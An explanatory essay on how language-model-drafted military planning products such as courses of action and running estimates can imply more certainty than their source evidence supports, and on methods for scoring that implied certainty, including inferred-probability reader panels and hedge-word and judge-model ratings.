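# Implicit overconfidence in language-model courses of action and running estimates

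## Planning estimates and how their prose conveys certainty

A military planning document is overconfident when it leads readers to believe something more firmly than the evidence warrants. Often the overconfidence is implicit. A commander who reads that the port is open comes away about 95 percent sure, even though nobody wrote that figure. *Implied certainty* is how likely the text makes a statement seem, whether or not it gives a number. The *inferred probability* is the number a reader would assign to the statement from the text, setting aside personal opinion.

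Staff officers have always been able to write assured, well-ordered prose from a few reports, but a language model can do it faster than an officer can read them. No published study appears to have directly scored the certainty that such documents imply. Doing so requires combining research on forecasting, research on language models and a single benchmark of planning tasks, and some of the steps for combining them have only been proposed.

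### The documents and their readers

A headquarters plans by comparing *courses of action* (COAs), which are different ways for the force to carry out its mission, each developed in enough detail for the comparison. The headquarters records most of its reasoning in four kinds of product.

A staff section, such as intelligence or logistics, keeps its *running estimate* up to date throughout an operation. The section uses it to judge whether the current operation is going as the commander intends and whether the force can support the operations planned next. Villanueva, Harrell and colleagues take this description of its purpose from Army doctrine in *Staff Processes in LSCO Pt. 2*, a 2024 paper from the US Army's lessons-learned center. The estimate covers facts, assumptions, the state of friendly forces, enemy activities and capabilities, and civil considerations, followed by conclusions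 and recommendations with the associated risk. The commander reads it, as do the other sections, which build on its conclusions.

In the *COA comparison*, NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) has planners compare the options by their advantages and disadvantages, the commander's own selection criteria, how well each copes with the adversary's most likely and most dangerous moves, and risk. The planners then make a recommendation to the commander, usually in a decision briefing.

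The staff work on the *risk assessment* throughout the process. During mission analysis, they list each risk with its source, cause and consequences. They cannot yet rate likelihood or impact, because both depend on the COAs, which are developed later. Once the COAs exist, the staff rate each risk for every phase of each COA, and they update the ratings after comparing the COAs.

In a *commander's estimate*, the commander sets out the COAs considered and recommends one. The Lightning Press' *Joint Planning*, a page from a commercial publisher of military handbooks, lists it first among four levels of detail for a US joint plan, followed by the base plan, the concept plan and the full operation plan. Its readers can be very senior. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 5-0 Executive Summary* describes joint planning as helping the President and the Secretary of Defense decide when, where and how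 to use military force. Such readers are far removed from the *source packet*, the orders, intelligence reports and other documents from which the staff wrote the product, and may have only the wording to go on.

### Where assumptions, risks and branches have to appear

The list of contents for a running estimate comes from the U.S. Army's *Planning and Orders Production* (FM 5-0, 2022). Because the Army revises this manual, anyone scoring a real product should use the edition in force when the staff wrote it. The joint-service equivalent, JP 5-0, is harder to consult because web access to the current text requires a military access card, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy*, a chart dated March 2025. NATO's doctrine, which took effect on 17 June 2026, is open to anyone and fairly exact about what a plan must contain.

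A *planning assumption* is something not known to be true that planners treat as true so that planning can continue. NATO requires each assumption to be logical, realistic and necessary for planning to continue. Planners must never use one to remove a critical problem, such as what the adversary can do, or to credit their own side with capabilities it is unlikely to have. They enter each assumption into the risk process as a possible source of risk, and the briefing at which the commander chooses a COA must include an update on the assumptions.

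If an assumption turns out to be false, the staff have to plan a *branch*, an alternative prepared within the plan in case events don't go as expected. NATO's shorthand for a branch is "what if?". Planners tie branches to decision points, the moments by which the commander must choose. When the commander decides on a COA, the commander also tells the staff which branches to work out.

In one of NATO's worked examples, planners start from the fact that the existing seaports can handle only limited traffic. They deduce that the ports are inadequate for landing heavy forces quickly. They conclude, among other things, that they need ready alternatives, and they mark this need as a risk, as a branch and as something the commander needs information about. The starting fact has to be information "known to be true", which rules out guesses and stale reports.

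None of these rules requires anyone to write a number. When staff compare COAs against the commander's criteria, NATO lets them use free text, one-word grades such as good, medium and bad, numerical ratings or a simple ranking, whichever the commander prefers. The staff are supposed to recommend the COA with "the highest probability for mission success" within acceptable cost and risk, so they have to judge probability, but they may express that judgment entirely in words.

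Staffs also face pressure to leave their reasoning out of briefings. Villanueva and his coauthors complain that staffs bury commanders in raw data, such as vehicle counts and supply totals, and that the standard templates put conclusions last. They want conclusions and recommendations first, with the facts and assumptions treated as "homework" that the staff can produce on request. In their example, if 2 + 4 + 3 = 9, the staff should brief the nine. This seems like the right remedy for unreadable briefings, and they do want the risk briefed along with the conclusion. But the example works only because nobody doubts the inputs. When one of the inputs is a rumor, a commander who hears only "nine" cannot know that, and will ask for the homework only if something in the briefing prompts the question.

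### Language models enter the work

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, its generative AI platform, in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini, Lopez reported in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. Two announcements in 2026 brought the technology closer to use in military planning.

The first was Agent Network, which MeriTalk, a trade publication, dates to 25 June. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The agents do not select or strike targets on their own, and commanders make every decision. MeriTalk lists operational planning among the department's intended uses.

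ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's chatbot, followed on GenAI.mil in August. The Department of War presented it as a tool for document-heavy unclassified work, "including planning, policy, logistics, and administration", able to support more than three million personnel. *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026) cites a Defense One report that officials do not intend the models on GenAI.mil for combat.

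Officials did not mention running estimates or COA comparisons in either release, so the releases are evidence that models are used in planning generally, but not of how many estimates they have drafted. Still, options for a commander are effectively courses of action, and drafting a logistics section's estimate for an unclassified exercise is an obvious job for a chatbot cleared for planning documents. In US Air Force trials, which a later section covers, software generated courses of action outright. The promised speed also matters, because an officer who receives finished options in seconds has had no occasion to read the packet and so has not picked up the doubts that a slow reader would have noticed.

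### A fictional evacuation

Suppose that a crisis breaks out in a coastal country and a headquarters has to get civilians out. A language model reads the source packet and drafts this:

> COA 1 moves 2,000 civilians out by sea within 72 hours. The port is open. Host-nation buses carry evacuees to the pier. The militia will not interfere. COA 1 is the lowest-risk option.

The packet supports much less. It contains one two-day-old report that the port is open, a bus contract still under negotiation, and two conflicting reports on the militia.

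Every sentence in the draft could turn out to be true, and the only numbers a reader could dispute are the size and speed of the move. The draft still conveys too much certainty, in three ways.

*Assertive wording* is the easiest to spot. "The port is open" is a flat statement about the present, but the packet has only a single report about the day before yesterday. The sentence omits both the date and the thin sourcing. This is an *overstated fact*, a report that the source packet marks as uncertain and the planning product presents as settled. The sentence about the militia is worse, because the packet gives as much reason to doubt it as to believe it, and "will not" gives no sign of the conflicting report.

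The certainty of a statement is harder to judge in military prose than elsewhere, because "will" can express either an instruction or a prediction. In an order, "the battalion will secure the pier" is an instruction. "The militia will not interfere" has the same grammar but is a prediction, since the headquarters can't give the militia instructions. The draft's opening sentence falls somewhere between the two, because it describes what COA 1 is designed to do but a reader can easily take it as a forecast that the design will work.

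Flat wording is also sometimes correct. After the commander has chosen a COA, NATO wants the staff to describe it in "simple language so the meaning is unmistakable", and subordinates would not want an order full of qualifications. Flat wording is a problem in documents that people read before the decision, because judging how sure to be is part of making it.

*Unstated assumptions* are a separate problem. The sentence about the buses holds only if the two sides sign the contract in time and the drivers then turn up. It may be sensible to plan on that, but a reader of the draft can't see that the plan depends on it. "We assume that the bus contract will be in force before the evacuation begins" would probably pass NATO's tests, and it would give the commander something to ask about and the staff something to monitor. Softening the verb would not help much, because "host-nation buses should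 carry evacuees to the pier" still doesn't mention a contract. A later section discusses MA-Bench, a planning benchmark that is relevant to this kind of error.

Some assumptions are defective even when they are labeled. Listing "the militia will not interfere" under a heading for assumptions would have made the draft more honest, but it would still have removed a critical problem by supposing that an armed group will not act. The plan also rests on at least one assumption that it never states or hints at, which is that a port that was open two days ago will remain open for the next three days.

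*Missing branches* are harder to mark in the text because they are omissions. The draft has no alternative if the port closes, the buses don't arrive or a militia blocks the road, and a reader may reasonably assume that the staff considered these cases and found no need for one. NATO's sample decision-point matrix shows the kind of information that could be added. For a move to an alternate logistics base, it lists the warning signs that should prompt the move, the friendly arrangements that must be in place first, and the decision for the commander to take. An equivalent for the evacuation would list the signs that the port is closing, state whether an airfield and aircraft are ready, and give the latest time at which switching to the airfield would still get everyone out.

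It would be unfair to demand all of that from five sentences. Branches may appear elsewhere in the product, so a scorer should read all of it before marking one as missing. At the COA stage, NATO expects the commander to direct which branches are required, with detailed plans to come later. The commander needs to know at this stage that the plan depends on the port and that someone has thought about losing it.

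The last sentence of the draft, "COA 1 is the lowest-risk option," combines the errors of the earlier ones because it depends on the port, the buses and the militia together. If three independent conditions each have a 90 percent chance of holding, a plan that needs all three has a 73 percent chance. The last sentence should therefore express less certainty than any of the sentences it rests on, but it expresses just as much. It also compares COA 1 with the alternatives, so supporting it would require assessing them as carefully as COA 1, even if the account of COA 1 were correct.

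### Calibration, and three standards for a text

To call the draft overconfident is to compare its implied certainty with something, and there is more than one candidate.

The most familiar is what happened. Probabilities are *calibrated* when they agree with how often the statements turn out true. In symbols, for every probability $p$,

$$P(\text{statement is true} \mid \text{probability given or inferred} = p) = p.$$

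Suppose readers of many model-written plans infer from the wording that each of 200 statements has a 90 percent chance of being true. If about 180 come true, the plans are calibrated at that level. If only 140 do, the true rate is 70 percent, and the wording has left readers 20 points too confident. Calibration is a property of a collection of statements, so one correct prediction, such as "The militia will not interfere," does not show that the wording was well calibrated.

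The second standard is what the evidence supported when the staff wrote the product. The scorer ignores the outcome and judges how sure a careful reader of the source packet would have been. The militia sentence fails whatever the militia does, because two conflicting reports cannot justify "will not". A draft can also meet this standard and still count as a miss in the outcome record. For example, a draft might call the port "very likely" to be open because the packet has several fresh, independent reports that it is working. A ship might then run aground in the channel and close the port.

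The two standards can also give different results over a long record. Suppose a model hedges every statement at 70 percent, regardless of what its packets contain, in a headquarters where 70 percent of planning statements happen to come true. Over a year it would be calibrated. But it would repeatedly fail the evidence standard, because it would use identical wording for a port confirmed an hour ago and a port last heard of on Tuesday. The wording would not help a commander tell which parts of the plan to worry about.

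The third standard, the model's own uncertainty, applies only to text from a model. Researchers often estimate this uncertainty by asking the model the same question many times and measuring how far the answers agree. *Faithful calibration* is agreement between that internal confidence and the *decisiveness* of the wording, which is a rating from 0 to 1 of how confidently the wording puts a statement. For example, a model might draft the militia paragraph twenty times from the same packet. If the militia stays out of the way in eleven drafts and attacks the convoy in nine, a flat "will not interfere" overstates the model's confidence. If it stays out in all twenty, the same sentence is faithful, even though the packet is just as contradictory. A model can also meet the evidence standard but fail on faithfulness, as when it writes "the reports conflict, and interference is about as likely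 as not", which suits the evidence, but nearly always predicts no interference when asked directly.

The evidence standard is the useful one for a commander who must decide tonight, because it is the only one of the three that a staff officer can apply with just the draft and the packet. Outcomes are known too late, and a faithful report of the model's confidence helps little if the model has misread the file. Faithfulness is useful for fixing the system. If a model's conclusion changes from draft to draft but its wording is still "will not", the fault is in the wording, and a rewrite that expresses the doubt may fix it. If the model is given two contradictory reports and reaches its conclusion with high confidence every time, the fault is in its reading of the evidence, and training it to express its confidence more accurately would not change the sentence.

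## Turning a plan into statements with probabilities

To measure how certain a plan sounds, a scorer has to break it into statements that could turn out true or false. An officer might object that a plan contains no such statements because it gives instructions, not forecasts. Orders need to be worded without hedges, so a scorer who marked down every "will" would penalize good military writing.

The objection has some support in doctrine. The U.S. Marine Corps' planning manual, *MCDP 5* (1997), warns planners against "attempting to forecast and dictate events too far into the future". But it also says that planning "generates expectations", which can be wrong. Its notes cite a 1994 study of US Army plans by Evidence Based Research, which found that division and brigade plans lasted only about 65 percent as long as intended, and that about 58 percent of a plan's elements survived for the intended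 duration. An element can be dropped for good reasons, such as a better option appearing, so 58 percent is not the share of statements that were true, but it is still hard to reconcile with prose that presents every element as settled.

### Sorting orders from predictions

Scoring only the predictions, and not the orders, answers the objection. Since "will" can introduce either, the scorer can ask what would have gone wrong if the sentence proved false. If "the battalion will move at 0400" proves false, somebody failed to carry out an order, whereas if "the port will stay open" proves false, the headquarters was mistaken about the world.

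Many sentences both give an order and make a prediction. "The battalion will hold the pier by 0600" assigns a task, but it also predicts a result that depends on the road, the enemy and the time available. The scorer should set aside the order to take the pier and keep the prediction that the battalion will hold it by 0600 if given that order. The scorer would miss this prediction by asking only whether the headquarters commands the subject of the sentence, a quicker test that would class the sentence as a pure order. The opening line of the evacuation draft splits in the same way, into the task of loading the ships and a forecast that 2,000 people will be out within three days.

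In *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010) collected the objections to this kind of scoring that they heard most often from intelligence analysts. Some analysts said that a vaguely worded forecast can't be right or wrong. Others pointed out that a forecast event may fail to happen because a policymaker read the forecast and acted on it. This is an even bigger problem for plans, since a staff that expects trouble on a road will use another road. Still others wanted reviewers to judge whether the reasoning was sound given the facts at the time. That is essentially the evidence standard, which is good but works better alongside outcome scoring than as a replacement for it.

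Lehner and colleagues reply that the difficulty is a reason to measure, because people remember hard cases badly. They cite research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which analysts' memories of their own forecasts shifted by around 10 to 15 percent toward what had happened. They also suspect that analysts remember "may occur" as having meant "probable" when the event happens and "improbable" when it doesn't. If a reader writes down a number in advance, memory can't change it later.

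### The inferred probability method

In *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) worked out how to get probabilities from documents that contain none. In one of their examples, the forecasting company Stratfor gives an Iranian cleric "a fair chance" of winning a seat, which could mean 20 percent or 80 percent. Even "likely" is imprecise, and they cite an earlier study in which people's readings of the word ranged from 30 to 80 percent. Their method has four steps.

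1. An extractor goes through the document with a fixed set of rules and lists the future events it mentions.
2. Several readers receive the list together with the whole document. For each event they write down the probability that the document conveys, setting aside what they personally believe, and they may decline to answer. The researchers average the answers.
3. Other people, who have seen neither the document nor the readers' numbers, separately find out whether each event happened. They may answer that they don't know.
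4. Each event now has a probability and an outcome, so the researchers can apply the same measures that they would use on numerical forecasts.

*Rules for Composing Event Statements* (2011), the protocol for the 2012 study, requires the extractor to split compound sentences, add a time span where the document gives none, and keep the document's own words even when they are vague. The extractor also removes every expression of probability, so a judgment that new jihadist networks are "increasingly likely to emerge" becomes "there will be new jihadist networks", with dates added. The resulting list doesn't show how sure the document's authors were, so readers have to get that from the document itself.

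For example, a US National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq, a joint judgment of the US intelligence agencies, described outside actors as "not likely to be a major driver of violence" or of the prospects for stability. The extractor split this into two statements, one about violence and one about stability. Two readers gave the violence statement probabilities of 0.80 and 0.85, and a third declined to give one. Of the two people checking outcomes, one judged the statement false and the other couldn't tell. The researchers accepted the single verdict, so the statement scored an error of 0.83.

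The readers also assessed a statement from the same estimate about Turkey. The original text described Turkey as "determined to eliminate" a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq, and the extractor turned this into a statement that Turkey would eliminate it. The readers gave that statement probabilities of 0.70, 0.30 and 0.50. They probably disagreed because the text reports an intention and the statement predicts success, a difference that comes up often in plans. The mean of 0.50 hides the disagreement. Lehner and colleagues argued in 2010 that wide disagreement among readers is itself evidence that the forecast meant very little, so anyone using the method should report the spread as well as the mean.

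### How the method performed

The 2012 test covered 14 documents: nine Stratfor forecasts, three from the defense publisher Jane's, and the declassified judgments of two National Intelligence Estimates. The extractors found 237 events. Six staff members of MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, were the readers, and three of them read everything.

Those three agreed fairly well. On the 201 events for which all three gave a number, the intraclass correlation was 0.702, which is roughly the share of the variation in the numbers that comes from real differences between the statements rather than from differences between readers and noise. With all six readers on the two intelligence estimates, it was 0.623. Some readers also gave consistently higher numbers than others. The highest of the three averaged 0.711 across the events and the lowest 0.619, so the choice of reader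 alone could shift a result by about nine percentage points.

The researchers could determine whether 187 events had happened, and 115 had. They measured accuracy in two ways, and the results seem to contradict each other.

The mean absolute error, the average distance between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), was 0.356. That is poor, since answering "50 percent" every time would score 0.50. Even the events that did not happen had an average reading of 0.517. But the calibration was good. Across probability levels, the share of events that happened differed from the readers' number by an average of only 0.11. For instance, of the 51 events that readers put at about 0.9, 41 (80 percent) happened.

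Both results can be true because error depends on which events the authors chose to write about. Suppose that an author is perfectly calibrated and that every event in the document has probability $p$. A share $p$ of the events happen, each with an error of $1-p$, and the rest don't, each with an error of $p$. The expected error is therefore

$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p).$$

At $p = 0.75$ this comes to 0.375, slightly worse than the documents' actual score, even though the author has done nothing wrong. At $p = 0.95$ it is 0.095. Lehner and colleagues think the documents' authors left out easy predictions, because policymakers don't need to read about them, and mostly described events they expected to happen. About 61 percent of the readings fell between 0.7 and 0.9. That selection was bound to produce a high error and similar readings for events that happened and events that didn't.

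A plan has a similar bias. A COA consists almost entirely of events its authors expect to go right, so most readings will be near the top of the scale. Plans differ in that they contain many easy calls. A language model could lower its draft's average error by adding twenty safe statements about the number of trucks, while being just as overconfident about the militia. Lehner and colleagues suggest comparing documents by scoring them all against the same list of events. To compare a model's draft with a staff officer's draft of the same COA, the scorer should therefore write one list, have readers judge both texts against it, and let them decline to judge any event a text doesn't address.

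Hindsight could also have moved the readers' numbers toward the truth. For 11 of the 14 documents, they worked years after the events and might have known the outcomes. For the other three, Stratfor forecasts for 2011, they gave their numbers in March of that year. If hindsight had helped, the retrospective readings should have looked more accurate, but on comparable Stratfor forecasts they looked less accurate. The average gap from perfect calibration was 0.15 for the retrospective readings and 0.13 for the prospective ones, and the errors were 0.38 and 0.31.

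This is reassuring but not strong evidence, because the comparison is between different documents about different years. Of the 23 events in the prospective group that did not happen, 14 came from one forecast about Sudan, and readers had given those 14 an average probability of 7.5 percent. That document alone could account for the lower error. Lehner and colleagues do not claim that hindsight is harmless in general. Anyone scoring a new plan can avoid the problem by having readers assign probabilities on the day the model writes the draft.

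### Analysis reports against a prediction market

Six years later, Stastny and Lehner (2018) put the method to a harder test in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*. They drew 99 forecast questions from 41 reports by US intelligence analysts. They put the questions to a prediction market inside the intelligence agencies, where participants used points to buy and sell shares in outcomes, and the price served as the group's probability. Five experienced analysts who had not written the reports inferred probabilities from the text.

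The market was more accurate, with a mean absolute error of 0.302, compared with 0.416 for the probabilities that readers inferred from the reports. Market participants had newer information, but the readers' error fell only to 0.394 when they took current events into account.

Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, reanalyzed the data and found that they do not support the apparent advantage of crowds. The five analysts who read the reports had also given their own forecasts before opening them, and these were about as accurate as the market's. Their accuracy fell only when they had to work out what a report implied. It is difficult to tell from this design whether the reports or the analysts' reading of them caused the drop.

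On overconfidence, the calibration results are more worrying than the comparison with the market. Only 8 of the 24 events that readers rated 60 to 80 percent likely happened, and only 2 of the 22 they rated around 50 percent. The good calibration of 2012 was not repeated. Stastny and Lehner have no firm explanation, though they suspect that the questions were unusually hard.

Another possible cause is how they wrote the questions. In a fictional example of their procedure, a passage warns that a country is at greater risk of "widespread internal violence", and the question made from it asks about a clash with at least 100 deaths within one week, including at least 10 on each side. The narrow event is less likely than the broad one, so a reader who uses the broad probability to answer the narrow question will make the report look overconfident when the fault is in the question. The data don't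 particularly support this explanation, since the 28 questions that kept the reports' vaguer wording had about the same error (0.427) as the 71 precise ones (0.412). But those were different questions, and this mismatch is easy to avoid when writing statements for a plan.

Readers also disagreed more than in 2012. On 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, the probabilities they inferred were 50 points or more apart. In 153 of the 190 cases where readers revised their own forecasts after reading the reports, they moved toward the probability they had inferred. Implied certainty evidently affects what experienced people believe, even when they disagree about how much certainty a text implies.

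### A template for plans

The 2012 method, applied unchanged, would exclude most of a plan. Its extraction rules label any recommendation to the document's reader as a "policy" event, and the accuracy study leaves out every future event that depends on such a recommendation. This excludes little from an intelligence estimate, but nearly everything in a COA depends on a recommendation. For example, the civilians leave by sea only if the commander picks COA 1.

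*Rules for Composing Event Statements* includes a way to check claims that one event leads to another. If A and B both happen, or if neither happens, the claim counts as accurate. If A happens without B, it counts as inaccurate, and if B happens without A, it counts as irrelevant. Counting a claim as accurate when neither event happens would be far too generous to plans, because a headquarters may compare three COAs and carry out one. If the commander rejects COA 1 and no ships sail, the claim that COA 1 would have moved 2,000 people in 72 hours would count as accurate.

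Each statement in a plan needs to include the condition it depends on, and it should not be scored if that condition fails. The four-part template below follows this rule. It is a proposal, and no published study has tested it on military plans.

The *condition* is what has to happen before the statement applies, usually that the commander adopts the COA and the force carries it out. The *event* is what the text leads readers to expect. The *deadline* fixes when the event must have happened, or how long a state must last. The *test of truth* names the record or observation that would settle the matter. Each reader then estimates

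$$P(\text{event by the deadline} \mid \text{condition}).$$

For the evacuation draft, four of the five sentences fit the template.

| Words in the draft | Condition | Event | Deadline | Test of truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "COA 1 moves 2,000 civilians out by sea within 72 hours" | The commander adopts COA 1 and the force carries it out | At least 2,000 civilians leave by sea | 72 hours after the order to begin | Passenger lists show 2,000 or more civilians on ships that have left the harbor |
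| "The port is open" | None | Evacuation ships can dock | The hour of the draft | Harbor records for that hour |
| "Host-nation buses carry evacuees to the pier" | The commander adopts COA 1 and the force carries it out | Host-nation buses bring most of the evacuees to the pier | 72 hours after the order to begin | Counts at the pier show that more than half arrived on those buses |
| "The militia will not interfere" | The commander adopts COA 1 and the force carries it out | The militia does not attack, block or delay the evacuation | From the order to begin until 72 hours later | The incident log records no such act |

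The statement "COA 1 is the lowest-risk option" doesn't fit this method, because no single outcome could show whether it is true. Comparisons like this need separate treatment, which a later section covers.

The condition is the part most open to abuse. It should contain only the commander's decision and any "if" that the draft states. The first row, for example, should not include "and the port stays open". The plan obviously needs a port, but the draft didn't mention the risk of the port closing, and adding the condition would excuse that omission. If a scorer kept adding conditions, the statement would eventually become "COA 1 works if nothing goes wrong", which is true of almost any plan. If a draft does state "if the port stays open", the scorer should include that condition and look separately at how likely the draft makes it sound.

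"The port is open" has no condition because it describes the present. The 2012 study scored only future events, so including this row is another departure from the tested method. The row seems worth including because a false statement about the port today can ruin an evacuation as easily as a bad forecast can. It covers only what the draft states. The plan also depends on the port staying open for three more days, but the draft leaves that assumption unstated, so it needs a different check.

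Writing the table also shows how much the draft leaves unclear. It doesn't specify when the 72 hours start or whether "out" means out of the harbor or ashore somewhere safe. The scorer added "most" to the row about the buses because the draft gives no quantity. A strict test, such as every evacuee arriving by bus, would make the draft look more overconfident than it is, and a lax one, such as a single busload arriving, would make it look less so. The scorer should choose the reading an ordinary staff officer would take from the sentence, fix it before anyone gives a probability, and show readers the whole row so that they judge the same event that somebody will later check.

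Suppose that three readers now judge the first row. They write 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, so the inferred probability is

$$\frac{0.95 + 0.90 + 0.85}{3} = 0.90.$$

After reading the draft, readers are 90 percent sure that COA 1, if adopted, will get 2,000 civilians out within 72 hours. The instructions should state that this probability assumes the commander chooses COA 1. Otherwise, a reader who thought there was an even chance of that choice might write 0.45, half of 0.90. The three readers' numbers span only 10 points, compared with 40 for the statement about Turkey, so the sentence means much the same thing to all of them.

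### Choosing readers and keeping their beliefs out

Lehner and colleagues used professionals with some knowledge of the subject as readers, because such people were the documents' real audience. They also recommended that future studies include some readers without that knowledge, to measure how it affects the readings. For a plan, the natural choice is staff officers from other sections or headquarters, with perhaps one reader who knows nothing about the country. None of them should have written the draft or seen the source packet. An officer who knows that the report on the port is two days old will have trouble reading "the port is open" as a commander would. It would also be sensible to hide whether a person or a model wrote the text, since readers may have opinions about that. Some researchers use language models to judge wording, which the next section discusses.

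Three readers are probably enough for a first look. If a single reader's reliability is 0.702, the mean of three readers has a reliability of about 0.88 by the standard formula for averaging. But some readers give higher numbers overall than others, so the same people should read every draft in a comparison. In the 2012 study, the highest and lowest of the three main readers differed by 0.09 on average, so swapping one for the other would move a mean of three by about 0.03. A difference between 0.90 for one draft and 0.87 for another could therefore come entirely from a change of reader.

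Readers' personal beliefs are harder to deal with. A logistics officer who has run an evacuation and thinks that 72 hours is hopeless may write 0.60 for a sentence that everyone else reads as 0.90. Stastny and Lehner told their readers to "consider only what is written in the analytical product", then tested whether the probabilities they inferred still followed their own forecasts. A reader's forecast and inferred probability fell on the same side of the group's average inferred probability in 61 percent of cases, compared with about 50 percent expected for unbiased readers. Stastny and Lehner considered this a small effect.

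Mandel calculated a correlation of 0.52 between readers' own forecasts and the probabilities they inferred, and attributed it to the order of the questions. Readers had to state their own forecast first, then put it out of mind while giving the inferred probability on the same scale. Mandel found it implausible that they could, and compared them to judges, who cannot effectively disregard inadmissible evidence even when they know they should.

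Lehner and Stastny (2019) pointed out in *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)* that some correlation is inevitable. If someone forecasts next year's temperatures in Toronto and then copies the forecast from a weather site, the two sets of numbers will agree closely because both show warm summers, even though the copying is unbiased. The fair baseline is the correlation between one reader's beliefs and a different reader's inferences, which can't come from personal bias. That correlation averaged 0.26, compared with 0.43 when the beliefs and inferences came from the same reader. The difference between the squares of the two correlations is about 0.12, so they estimated very roughly that personal belief accounts for 12 percent of the variation in the inferred numbers.

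The baseline improves on the raw correlation, and 12 percent seems tolerable for an average over many statements. But it rests on only five readers, whose individual correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.73, so one strongly opinionated reader in a panel of three could still distort the result for a particular plan. Lehner and Stastny also argue that they were measuring reports as readers understood them, so bias in the reading would help explain a report's poor score without making the score invalid. That argument works for judging how well reports inform their audience, but less well for comparing two drafts to find out which wording conveys more certainty, because there the readers' prior views only add error.

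The problem Mandel raised about order is easy to fix by having readers infer all the probabilities before they give any of their own beliefs, as Lehner and colleagues did for the 2011 forecasts. Reading the draft will have influenced those beliefs, so a separate group who never see it could estimate the same events from a neutral description of the situation. If a reader's inferences follow their own beliefs much more closely than those of the other readers, the scorer should report the result with and without that reader. In the evacuation example, removing the reader who wrote 0.95 would lower the mean from 0.90 to 0.875, and removing the one who wrote 0.85 would raise it to 0.925.

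## Rating how assertive the wording is

A panel of three readers might spend an hour rating a draft that a model wrote in seconds, so a headquarters that wants to check every draft needs a faster method. Researchers have automated the rating in three main ways: counting hedges and certainty words, looking up each phrase in a survey of what people take it to mean, and having a second language model rate how firm the text sounds. The methods differ most on a sentence like "The port is open", which is about as firm as an English sentence can be but contains no word that marks it as firm.

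### Counting hedges and certainty words

Counting terms from a lexicon takes little effort, and anyone can check the result by hand. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) applies this method to medical notes that an AI system drafts and a clinician then edits, much as a staff officer would work with a model's estimate. Reviewers labeled 386 of the lexicon's 536 terms as moving a text toward uncertainty, 46 as moving it toward certainty and 104 as neutral. There are probably more uncertainty terms because English has many ways to soften a claim, while a writer can state a claim without any special word.

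Counting hedges and boosters misses the assertiveness of a flat statement such as "The port is open". *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses a short list of hedges, such as "might" and "probably", and of boosters, such as "clearly" and "definitely". The port sentence contains no words from that list, so it gets the same score as a page number, which asserts nothing, and a draft made up entirely of flat assertions would look neutral.

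Matching rules cause further errors. *Who Flips?* (2026), which describes its word lists as "lightweight proxies", counts "but", "while" and "yet" as hedges, even when those letters appear inside longer words. A logistics estimate would therefore gain a hedge each time it mentioned a distribution point, because "distribution" contains "but". *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment* matches only whole words and ignores any marker with "not" or a similar word in the three words before it. This stops "not clearly" from counting as confident, but it also means that "the militia is not likely to interfere" contains no hedge. "The militia is unlikely to interfere" has none either, because "unlikely" isn't on the list. *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation* (2025) counts "must" as a certainty word, so it would wrongly score the requirement "evacuees must carry identification" as an expression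 of certainty.

A count can still flag a ten-page estimate that has no hedges, or show that an editor removed half the hedges from a draft. It can't measure how sure a reader will be about the port.

### Looking phrases up in a survey

Surveys do supply a probability for such phrases. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) takes its probabilities from a meta-analysis that averages people's readings of 35 expressions, from "impossible" to "definite". *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) reproduces the results of another survey for 16 phrases. The median respondent took "likely" to mean 70 percent, "highly likely" 90 percent and "unlikely" 20 percent. Respondents agreed more on "likely", where the middle half of the answers ran from 65 to 75 percent, than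 on "improbable", where it ran from 5 to 22 percent.

Looking up phrases one at a time is awkward when a sentence has two. "We believe the port is probably open" contains a 75 percent phrase and a 70 percent phrase, and the survey gives no rule for combining them. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) criticize word-by-word mapping for this reason and because it ignores context. They rate the whole statement and represent the result as a spread of probabilities that different readers might infer, with a mean and a measure of how closely the readers agree. This fits the advice to report a reader panel's spread along with its mean, although Yeh and colleagues got the ratings for their phrase list from language models.

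An unhedged sentence such as "The port is open" contains no probability phrase to look up, so the scorer has to choose a number for it. Most sentences in a plan are unhedged, and using 1.0 where readers would have said 0.9 adds ten percentage points of apparent overconfidence to each of them.

### Asking a model to rate decisiveness

The third method produces the decisiveness rating, $D$, and handles bare assertions directly. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) had a judge model split each response into assertions and rate each one. From "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961", the judge would extract a firm assertion about his job and a weaker one about his birth year.

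Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) used a version of the same prompt in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*. The prompt includes example sentences with scores. A sentence saying that someone was "probably born" in a French town scores 0.689, and "The answer is 100." scores 1.0. "The port is open" also has no hedge, so the judge should score it at or near 1.0.

The three methods give these results for three sentences about the port. The counts use the short list from *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment*. The ratings for "probably" and "unlikely" are Liu and Cohan's averages for other sentences with the same hedge, and the rating for the bare assertion is the one the prompt implies.

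| Sentence | Word count | Survey median | Judge's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The port is open." | No hedge, no booster | No phrase to look up | About 1.0 |
| "The port is probably open." | One hedge | 0.70 | About 0.68 |
| "The port is unlikely to close." | No hedge, no booster | 0.20 (that it closes) | About 0.20 (that it closes) |

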